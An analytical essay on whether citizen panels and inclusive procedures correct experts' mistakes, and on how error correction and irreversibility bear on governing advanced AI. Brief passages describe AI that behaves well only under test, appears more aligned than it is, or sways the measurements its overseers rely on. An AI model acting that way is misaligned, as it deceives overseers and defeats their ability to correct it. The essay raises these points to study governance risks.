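The most famous cases of lay people being right arose outside citizen panels. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne describes sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected hills and expected to lift the ban after three weeks. Its scientists assumed that the soil would soon lock the caesium away, as clay soils do. But plants kept absorbing it from the acid peat of the hills, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

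The farmers caught several mistakes. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when they cannot roam, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. Scientists first attributed it all to Chernobyl, but later accepted that about half came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the site. But the farmers did not find the most expensive mistake, which was about how caesium behaves in peat. Scientists corrected that one by taking more measurements.

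Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes how American AIDS activists challenged the rules of drug trials in the late 1980s. To get a clean comparison, researchers often barred participants from taking other medicines, sometimes including ones that prevented a deadly pneumonia. The activists, many of whom had HIV, pointed out that desperate patients would join anyway and break the rules. Some secretly took other drugs, or shared their pills in case some of them were getting a placebo. A trial with strict rules could therefore be less reliable than a looser one. Some government statisticians agreed, researchers relaxed the rules, and activists won seats on the committees that planned trials.

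The activists also made mistakes. They pressed for faster approval of new drugs, and some later regretted it because doctors had too little evidence about which drugs worked.

Both cases are good evidence that outsiders can find errors in experts' plans, and Epstein's is also evidence that outsiders can change decisions. But people remember these cases because the outsiders were right, so the cases don't show how often outsiders raise false alarms.

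### Asteroids and genetically modified crops

In 2014 NASA was planning to put either a whole asteroid about 10 metres wide or a boulder from a much larger one into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could visit it. A network called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) held day-long public forums on the choice in Phoenix and Boston. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, written by two of the organisers, reports that ECAST paid participants $100 each and tried to avoid people with links to the space industry. It had planned for up to 80 people in each city, and 98 came to the first forum.

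Participants favoured the boulder by 3 to 1, largely because that mission would teach NASA more about deflecting dangerous asteroids. NASA saw the early results before it decided, and *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (ASU News, 2015) reports that NASA chose the same option.

The forums may have had little effect on the decision. Jason Kessler, who ran the NASA side, writes that the results were not among the formal criteria. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, thought public support might have tipped the balance, but he had expected people to choose the boulder because it was the logical choice. If he was right, the citizens agreed with the experts and did not correct an error.

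A session on who should protect the Earth from asteroids gives better evidence that the citizens contributed something new. Participants thought of twice as many plausible problems as the background material listed. But that material was a summary for beginners, so specialists may already have known about the other problems.

The forums also depended on what NASA was willing to discuss. ECAST's social scientists had drafted broad questions about the whole programme, which some NASA managers took as criticism. Kessler's team wanted to discuss how to capture an asteroid rather than why NASA should. The programme was cancelled in 2017, so asking whether it was worth doing might have been more useful.

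Britain's *GM Nation?* debate on genetically modified crops, in the summer of 2003, was much larger and more open. Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned the questionnaire. More than half of them never wanted the crops grown in Britain. But people with strong views were the most likely to take part. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, surveyed a representative sample of about 1,400 people. Only 36 per cent of that sample opposed genetically modified food, and 13 per cent supported it. Most of the rest were undecided or had mixed feelings.

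The organisers had foreseen this problem and recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue before. The recruits met twice, two weeks apart, and studied the subject in between. They became more worried about the risks as they learned more, although they also accepted some of the benefits. So the open meetings exaggerated the opposition, but ignorance does not explain all of it.

In 2004 the government rejected genetically modified beet and oilseed rape and approved one type of maize with conditions. It relied mainly on field trials, in which the beet and rape had harmed wildlife and the maize had not. In this case, ecologists with a good experiment found the hazard that mattered most to the decision.

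Self-selection makes a debate a poor measure of public opinion, but it may help find hazards. A sheep farmer who knows that an experiment will fail is much more likely to attend an open meeting about sheep than to be among 77 people chosen for having no connection with the subject.

### What lay people add to lists of AI harms

For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to think of uses for current AI and for a much more capable system five to ten years away. Each participant then chose one use and described its benefits, how people might misuse it and what would happen if it worked badly. They also considered what would happen if nobody developed it.

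Some of the harms participants described were missing from expert classifications or appeared there in less detail. For instance, about 6 per cent mentioned a loss of trust in institutions, such as patients losing confidence in doctors whose AI had made mistakes. Participants seldom mentioned environmental harm or the treatment of workers who prepare training data, both of which the experts had listed.

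A harm missing from one list may still be well known to other experts. About a tenth of the participants worried that misuse of AI would make people depend on it too much. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* includes over-reliance among its 24 risks. Its experts ranked over-reliance 20th for severity, but it came 8th when they chose the three risks that most concerned them. They knew about the risk but were unsure how much weight to give it, and citizens could reasonably help them decide.

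Participants in *Particip-AI* also considered what people would lose if a use of AI never existed. Their ratings of that loss were a better predictor of whether they wanted the use developed than their ratings of the harms of developing it. A planner imposing a settlement may give such losses too little weight if they worry mainly about catastrophe.

Lay people seem much less likely to find hazards that begin inside a company. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Most knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they often missed failures caused by developers' earlier choices, such as how to collect data. The most dangerous faults in advanced AI may be of this second sort. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its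 users will probably notice nothing until it is too late to prevent harm.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a written set of principles for their behaviour. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on each other's. The researchers selected the most widely supported rules, combined and reworded them, and trained a model on the result. They then compared it with a model trained on a constitution that Anthropic had written.

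The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability from the experiment's public constitution, and that this had reduced stereotyping. This is probably the clearest case of lay people correcting an AI company's priorities and changing what it did. It is a small one, since Anthropic kept control of the rest of Claude's constitution and could have got the same advice from a disability organisation.

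Researchers also can't be sure which principles reduced the bias. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the results but notes that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to catch errors. If only 2 per cent of participants know about a hazard, organisers who keep the proposals with the widest support may discard the most useful one. An organiser looking for hazards should investigate unusual suggestions even if most people ignore or reject them.

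### Citizen panels on AI

EPFL, a Swiss university, held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to correct for age, sex, education and political views. The weighting could not correct for interest in AI, and only 2.5 per cent of those invited had volunteered.

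The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Most were already familiar to specialists. None of the proposals deals directly with losing control of advanced systems, even though 63 per cent of respondents to the questionnaire were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly did ask in its preamble for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

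The briefing may have influenced what the assembly emphasised. The main expert came from the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped fund the event, and his introduction covered Swiss AI initiatives. In one proposal, the assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of who should receive it. On average, participants also left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated the organisers as very neutral, and they may simply have learned that AI was more useful than they had thought. But people new to a subject would find it hard to notice what a briefing had left out.

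The Danish method reduces this problem by letting the panel help choose the experts. For another November 2025 event, a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India, academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The forum's partners included Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were how people should use AI agents and where they saw most value in them. They did not include whether companies should build agents at all.

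Participants were happy for agents to do routine tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless users had safeguards such as approving an action before the agent completed it. The forum was useful evidence that people want this safeguard, but developers had already thought of it. OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm important actions when it came out in January 2025.

The Stanford events use *deliberative polling*, in which a large sample answers the same questions before and after discussion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises the method for making participants choose among options defined by someone else. An error that all the options share would therefore go uncorrected. Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies let people write their own proposals, so they are better suited to finding such errors.

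One advantage of deliberative polls is that they often include a control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law in which 254 people deliberated and 340 did not. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an earlier forum, sponsored by Meta, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls. The NASA forums and the Swiss assembly had no control group.

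A control group can show that discussion, rather than something in the news that week, changed people's minds, but not that they moved closer to the truth. Suppose support for a safety rule rises from 50 to 65 per cent among participants and from 50 to 53 per cent among controls. Deliberation then accounts for about 12 points of the rise, but the rule may still be a bad one.

There is even less evidence that panels change AI policy. A randomly selected assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, gave its report to the county council on 8 July 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* says the assembly recommended staff training, regular reports and keeping officials accountable when they use AI. A county can act on such advice fairly easily. National governments have mostly asked citizens for written comments instead, and *Lost in Translation* (2025)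 argues that governments take little notice of them.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the whole world and be independent of governments and AI companies. Their main reason is trust. Each company or country would slow down if it believed its rivals were doing the same, but evaluators engaged by the companies cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly might help build that trust even if it never found a mistake in an expert's report.

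### Experience or lay status

Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that the Cumbrian farmers were right because they had spent their lives with hill sheep, not because they were ordinary citizens, as others had concluded. They call such people experts without certificates. They think a technical discussion should include everyone with relevant experience, whether or not they have qualifications, but that it gains little from people with neither. They still think everyone should have a say in political decisions.

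If finding errors depends on having relevant experience, choosing panel members by lottery is an inefficient way to find them. Suppose that one person in 50 has the experience a problem requires. A Danish panel of 14 has about a 25 per cent chance of including such a person, and an assembly of 40 has about a 55 per cent chance. An organiser who knows which experience matters can invite people who have it. For rules about AI in hospitals, these might include nurses who already work with diagnostic software and patients whom it has misdiagnosed.

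Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans took for granted what the question was. Someone has to decide what a technical discussion is about, and experts often do so without noticing they have made a choice. In the NASA forums, for example, whether to visit an asteroid at all was partly a question about what public money is for, which engineering experience could not settle.

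Each argument seems right about a different task. Experience helps people notice that a plan won't work, while a cross-section of the public can notice that planners have asked the wrong question or given too little weight to something people care about. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends a similar division. Assemblies would decide in advance what risks are acceptable and how far officials may go in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed and sometimes secret information. An assembly could later review whether officials had stayed within the limits.

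Nobody has lived with a superintelligence as the farmers had lived with sheep, so no group has practical experience of its dangers. Experience with current systems may help, but perhaps not much if later systems fail in new ways.

### Citizens against outside specialists

An imposer could reply that a varied group of outside specialists would catch everything a citizen panel catches, and sooner. ECAST and NASA took about seven months, from May to December 2014, to get from their first planning meeting to raw results from their forums. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, a delay that long carries a risk of about 3 per cent. If the imposer has a 70 per cent chance of choosing well, the panel would have to raise that chance to more than 72 per cent to be worth the wait. Specialists who reported within a month would need to raise it by less than half a percentage point.

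None of the studies above compares the two groups directly, but researchers could. They could take 40 AI systems that hospitals, schools or government offices were about to introduce, and have four groups review each one:

- the developer's own safety staff
- 12 outside specialists from varied fields
- 12 people who would work with the system or depend on it
- 12 citizens chosen by lottery

Every group would get the same documents and time, and could question the same experts. Each would list possible harms and estimate how likely they were. Two years later, judges who did not know which group had written each list would compare the lists with what had happened.

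The most important result would be how many real harms each outside group found that the developer had missed. Suppose the developer missed 320 harms. The specialists found 96 of these and the citizens found 64, but 48 were on both lists. Adding the citizens would then catch only 16 more harms, or 5 per cent of the 320. If only 10 were on both lists, it would catch 54 more, and the case for including citizens would be much stronger. The judges would also have to count false alarms, since a group could find almost every harm by listing everything it could think of.

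Researchers would need about 300 missed harms to distinguish reliably between a group that finds 30 per cent of them and one that finds 20 per cent. They would probably need more, because harms from the same system tend to be related.

Testing whether citizens correct the weight experts give to competing values would require a different method, because no later event can prove that privacy matters more than convenience. Researchers could give the specialists and the lottery panel the same forecast of a system's effects and ask each group whether to introduce the system. They could then ask a much larger random sample who had studied the same forecast, and see which group's answer was closer to the sample's. To measure whether the citizens' report influences decisions, they could send it to half of the hospitals, schools and offices before those institutions decide and to the other half afterwards.

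## Correcting mistakes, and mistakes that cannot be undone

Even careful experts and citizens will miss some faults when they review an AI settlement. Fixing those faults later depends on *error correction*, an institution's ability to detect its own mistakes and reverse them without unbearable losses. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this mattered more in politics than choosing the right rulers. If he was right, a broad procedure could be the better choice even when its members judge no better than the people who would impose a settlement.

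### From choosing rulers to removing them

Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, observed that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He asked instead how people can set up a state so that they can remove bad rulers without violence. He thought the best answer so far was to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He did not claim that majorities are usually right, and he called the method very imperfect.

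In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), Popper divided states by whether their people can remove a government without bloodshed. Where they can, he argued, it does not matter who rules. A government that voters can dismiss also has a strong incentive to keep them content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his defence of democracy came largely from his view of science, in which researchers make progress by testing ideas and discarding those that fail.

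This requires much less of voters than the jury theorem does. Popper quoted the Athenian leader Pericles, who said that only a few people may come up with a policy but everyone can judge it. Popper admitted that people often judge badly, but living under a government gives them some qualification to judge it. A public that forecasts AI progress poorly could still notice that a settlement had shut down a useful hospital system, though it probably wouldn't notice that a model behaved well only during tests.

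The physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's idea from rulers to policies. Thousand Nations' *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011) quotes him arguing that we should judge a political system by how well it removes bad leaders and policies, rather than by how well it chooses good ones. He also thinks that asking who should rule encourages violence, because people who are sure the right rulers are in charge treat opponents as enemies of what is right, and people who are sure the wrong ones are in charge feel entitled to use force. A company that believed only it could be trusted with AGI might easily see its critics as enemies of what is right.

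In a 2021 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch complained that libertarians already know what society they want in a hundred years. He said they will make mistakes in setting it up, and that correcting those mistakes will matter much more than getting everything right at the start. The same complaint applies to anyone with a detailed plan for the world after superintelligence.

Popper and Deutsch do not give a reason to consult everyone. A prime minister with three advisers would pass Popper's test if voters could dismiss the prime minister. But a worldwide settlement that one country imposed would fail it for everyone outside that country.

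Kuypers (2026) adds in *The Cost of Bad Rulers* that replacing bad decision-makers should be easy as well as peaceful. Customers can leave a bad company, but children can hardly ever replace their parents, so Kuypers argues that parents should use their authority with restraint. Nobody could leave a worldwide AI settlement either, so by the same reasoning those who impose it should make as few rules as possible.

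### What people need to correct a mistake

Correcting a mistake takes four things, and an imposed settlement can damage each of them:

- **Detection.** Someone has to notice the mistake. A worldwide halt would remove much of the evidence about the halted systems.
- **Freedom to report it.** Mill's critics must be able to speak without fear for their jobs or liberty.
- **Power to reverse it.** Those in charge must be willing to change the policy, or other people must be able to replace them. An imposer with far better AI than anyone else could ignore courts, strikes and elections.
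- **A reversible state of affairs.** Governments can lift a cap on training. They cannot recall published model weights, and they might be unable to take control back from an AI much more capable than they are.

If any of the four is missing, people cannot repair the mistake. If each is present 84 per cent of the time when the ones before it are present, people repair about half of all mistakes. If that figure is 56 per cent, people repair about a tenth.

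Mistakes would be much easier to correct under some imposed settlements than under others. If a government imposed a training cap but left the press, courts and elections alone, its own citizens would keep most of what they need to correct a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog's plan to let AIs make most decisions, with no human veto, would remove people's power to reverse a mistake, though the AIs might correct it themselves.

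### How inclusive procedures entrench mistakes

Popper's main practical example is a warning about inclusion. Proportional representation gives each party a share of seats that matches its share of votes, so parliament reflects a wider range of opinion. This system also tends to produce many parties and coalition governments. Popper argued that voters cannot hold any one party responsible for what a coalition does. A leader whose party loses its majority may also stay in power by finding a small partner, even though most voters wanted a change. He therefore preferred two large parties, although that leaves many people without a party they agree with.

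Inclusive procedures also tend to have many *veto points*, where someone can block a change. These can stop bad new policies, but they also make bad existing policies harder to fix. Suppose an AI treaty can be amended only if all thirty member countries agree. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a necessary amendment, the amendment will pass only about 21 per cent of the time.

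American Prohibition is an example of this. The constitutional amendment that banned the sale of alcohol needed two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so it had unusually broad support when the states ratified it in 1919. Repeal needed similar majorities and did not come until December 1933.

A Thousand Nations argues that democracies are good at removing bad leaders but very bad at removing bad policies, and recommends giving people the power to leave. Many treaties give states that power. But a state can also leave to do what the treaty forbids. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty with an easy exit would have the same weakness.

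A majority can also vote to end error correction. Popper pointed out that people have voted for dictatorship, and he held that no majority, however large, should be entitled to give up the power to dismiss governments. Deutsch said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that if a country introduces voting without other institutions, 51 per cent of the people will dispossess the other 49. He thought voting works much better when people introduce it gradually alongside rights and habits of criticism. A world assembly on AI would similarly need limits on what it could decide, including a rule against making its decisions permanent.

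### Adding repair to the comparison

In the basic comparison, inclusion wins if *d* is below 1 − *p*/*q*, but this treats every bad settlement as final. Let *r* be the chance that people find and repair a mistake in an imposed settlement, and *r′* the same chance for a settlement that a broad procedure chose. Imposition can succeed immediately or after a repair, so it scores

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

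The broad procedure scores

(1 − *d*)[*q* + (1 − *q*)*r′*].

Suppose both procedures choose well 70 per cent of the time, but people repair only 10 per cent of mistakes in an imposed settlement and 50 per cent in an inclusive one. Imposition scores 0.73. The inclusive procedure scores 0.85 if no catastrophe interrupts it, so it is better as long as *d*, the chance of such a catastrophe, is below 1 − 0.73/0.85, or about 0.14. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, it would be worth deliberating for almost three years. The inclusive procedure can be better even if it is less accurate. If the imposers chose well 80 per cent of the time, they would score 0.82, and the inclusive procedure would still be better for any *d* below about 0.035.

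A critic of imposition has to show that *r′* is higher than *r*. If the imposers protected free speech and made their settlement easy to repeal, *r* might also be 0.5, and acting at once would be better. If every member of a broad procedure could veto repairs, *r′* might be only 0.1, and acting at once would again be better.

Repair is also imperfect. If the harm done in the meantime makes a repaired settlement worth only 0.8, the tolerable *d* falls from 0.14 to about 0.12. People can also repeal a good settlement by mistake if repeal is easy. If they wrongly abandoned a tenth of the broad procedure's good settlements, without spoiling any imposed ones, the tolerable *d* would be about 0.06.

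### When nobody gets a second try

People cannot correct their errors if the first one kills everyone. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that people learned to manage danger by trial and error, from disasters such as earthquakes, epidemics and reactor accidents, which were terrible for those affected but which humanity survived. He counts the first atomic explosion as the first existential risk that humans created, because some people had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which would have left nobody to correct the physicists' calculations.

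Yudkowsky's argument about AGI has the same structure. He accepts that trial and error works, and wrote in *AGI Ruin* that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which alignment ideas were sound. But weaker systems may not reveal that an AI can learn to look more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence, around half of those problems will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they observe.

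Other technologies could also remove the chance to correct a mistake. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that safety from dangerous technology could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes this but worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. If a single wrong decision could release such a recipe, people would have to be right every time. With a 99 per cent chance of being right on each of a hundred independent decisions, they would have only about a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes.

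The term *d* in the formula already accounts for a catastrophe during deliberation. But a settlement can also contain a fatal mistake, such as a training cap set too high, which nobody could repair whether the settlement was imposed or inclusive. In the table, some share of bad settlements is fatal, and people repair the rest at the earlier rates of 10 and 50 per cent.

| Share of bad settlements that are fatal | Score for imposing | Score for inclusion, before delay | Inclusion is better if *d* is below |
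|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.02 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | never |

If every mistake is fatal, *r* and *r′* are both zero, and error correction gives no advantage. Yudkowsky would probably put AI near the bottom of the table, while someone who thinks most bad settlements would be unfair or wasteful but survivable would put it nearer the top.

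However, a permanent settlement is a one-time choice. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He writes that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover. Humanity could not recover from an empire that nobody could ever overthrow. A settlement that banned advanced AI or fixed one group's values for ever might therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

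Irreversibility therefore counts against both recklessly building AI and permanently imposing a settlement. Suppose a permanent settlement would cut the chance of extinction from 30 to 5 per cent, but also carry a 20 per cent chance of locking in an outcome about as bad. The total chance of an irreversible disaster would fall only from 30 to 25 per cent. A temporary settlement with the same protection but only a 2 per cent chance of lock-in would reduce it to 7 per cent.

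The reply is weaker against a short halt. Some people will die during a mistaken two-year halt of diseases that better AI might have cured, but governments can end the halt, whereas extinction is permanent.

### Keeping good futures within reach

If irreversible mistakes are the worst kind, it may be better to aim for a good position than for a particular future. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed this in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who does not know what career to choose but gets a good education to keep several options open.

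MacAskill contrasts his approach with utopianism and with the "piecemeal engineering" that Popper preferred. Utopians decide what the perfect society is and try to build it, but past utopias now look horrible to most people. In piecemeal engineering, people solve the most urgent problems one by one without an overall plan. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance for the arrival of superintelligence, because many huge problems will come at once. For instance, people will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

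His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. People should also keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time.

The last item on the list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Someone must decide which arrangements to protect, and this stability will make any mistakes in them harder to fix. A society could reduce the problem by protecting only the means of changing its mind, such as elections and free debate. MacAskill also leaves open who should bring about a viatopia. A small group could try to impose one, much as Soares wanted a group to end the danger first and leave values until later.

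MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson strongly objected in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), which quotes proposals for it to last centuries, tens of thousands of years or even a million years.

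Hanson argues that many small decisions by individuals add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. To prevent all such changes for centuries, governments would have to coordinate far more strongly and intrusively than they would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a world that never changed, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could use its veto to make the reflection permanent.

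A defender could reply that the reflection need only prevent irreversible changes, not those that are merely expensive to reverse. But the two are hard to separate, because with enough money and cooperation, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Cost therefore matters a great deal in practice.

EA Forum's *Long reflection* also notes that humanity might have to make large, irreversible decisions about global governance or cognitive enhancement, even though the reflection was supposed to settle those decisions. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress, which is plausible because people learn partly by trying things.

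There is still a case for slowing down. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too flawed to build powerful AI, partly because they do not realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. Fixing this would take a long time and might not succeed. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so his objection applies much less to a short pause in training frontier models than to a thousand-year reflection.

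### Checks that fail together

Even a settlement with good safeguards could become impossible to correct if AI becomes far more capable than its overseers. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that existing ways of controlling power assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

Central banks show how these controls normally work. Legislators can see what a bank does, make its leaders justify it, and eventually replace them. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, legislators can still question its leaders and compare inflation with the target, so a weakness in one check does not ruin the others.

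Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited task, such as checking whether states obey a treaty. People could override it, and would have to renew its authority regularly. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. But its overseers might not understand its reasons or be able to tell whether its explanations were good. They could not rely on results either, because the AI could influence the measurements they used to judge it. All of their checks would therefore depend on an ability to evaluate the AI that they might lack.

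Suppose three checks each miss a serious mistake 30 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. If they all depend on one ability that the overseers lack in 30 per cent of cases, all three miss it 30 per cent of the time.

Rost considers only a single AI but suggests that several AIs with different goals could check each other. That would help less if the AIs made the same mistakes, as language models acting as judges often do. Another suggestion is to give an AI authority only where people can judge the results for themselves.

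An assembly of the whole world would have the same problem if it delegated power to such an AI, so *r′* could fall almost as low as *r*. This gives defenders of imposition a fairly good argument for a cap that keeps AI within human understanding, because the cap would protect all the checks at once and a broad procedure might agree on one too late. But the argument supports limiting AI, so it counts against any imposer who would use a superintelligence to enforce the limit.

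### Temporary and permanent emergency measures

In an emergency, the ancient Romans could act quickly without giving up power for ever by appointing a dictator for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. As Rost recounts, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. But the limit worked only while other Romans could enforce it. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

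Modern emergency powers tend to persist too. Rost cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who argue that the mechanisms for ending such powers are weaker than those for granting them. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

A temporary AI measure can still be better than either waiting or imposing a permanent settlement. Suppose the chance of catastrophe during deliberation is 0.3. A broad procedure that would otherwise score 0.85 then scores about 0.60, while imposing a permanent settlement scores 0.73, as before. The imposers could instead cap AI training temporarily and let the broad procedure choose what comes next. If the cap has a 70 per cent chance of cutting the risk to 0.05, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, this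 plan scores about 0.74.

But the imposers would have to keep their promise to hand over the decision. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they refuse, and a refusal counts as a failure, the plan scores about 0.60, no better than waiting without a cap. They could make it harder for themselves to refuse by giving other governments control of some of the inspectors and chips from the start.

An expiry date can also end a measure that people still need. Suppose a cap must last twenty years to prevent a catastrophe, and each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of being approved. With two-year terms, the cap needs nine renewals and has about a 63 per cent chance of lasting long enough. With five-year terms, it needs three and the chance rises to about 86 per cent, but a mistaken cap could go unreviewed for five years. Governments could reduce the danger of an accidental lapse by allowing one short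 extension while they finish a review.

The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban that would end once there is scientific agreement and public support, not on a set date. Such a ban could not lapse by accident, but a minority of scientists might be able to keep a mistaken one in place for ever, which is Hanson's worry about the long reflection. A compromise would be to require a large majority to end the ban in its first few years and a smaller majority after that, with independent specialists publishing the evidence before each vote.
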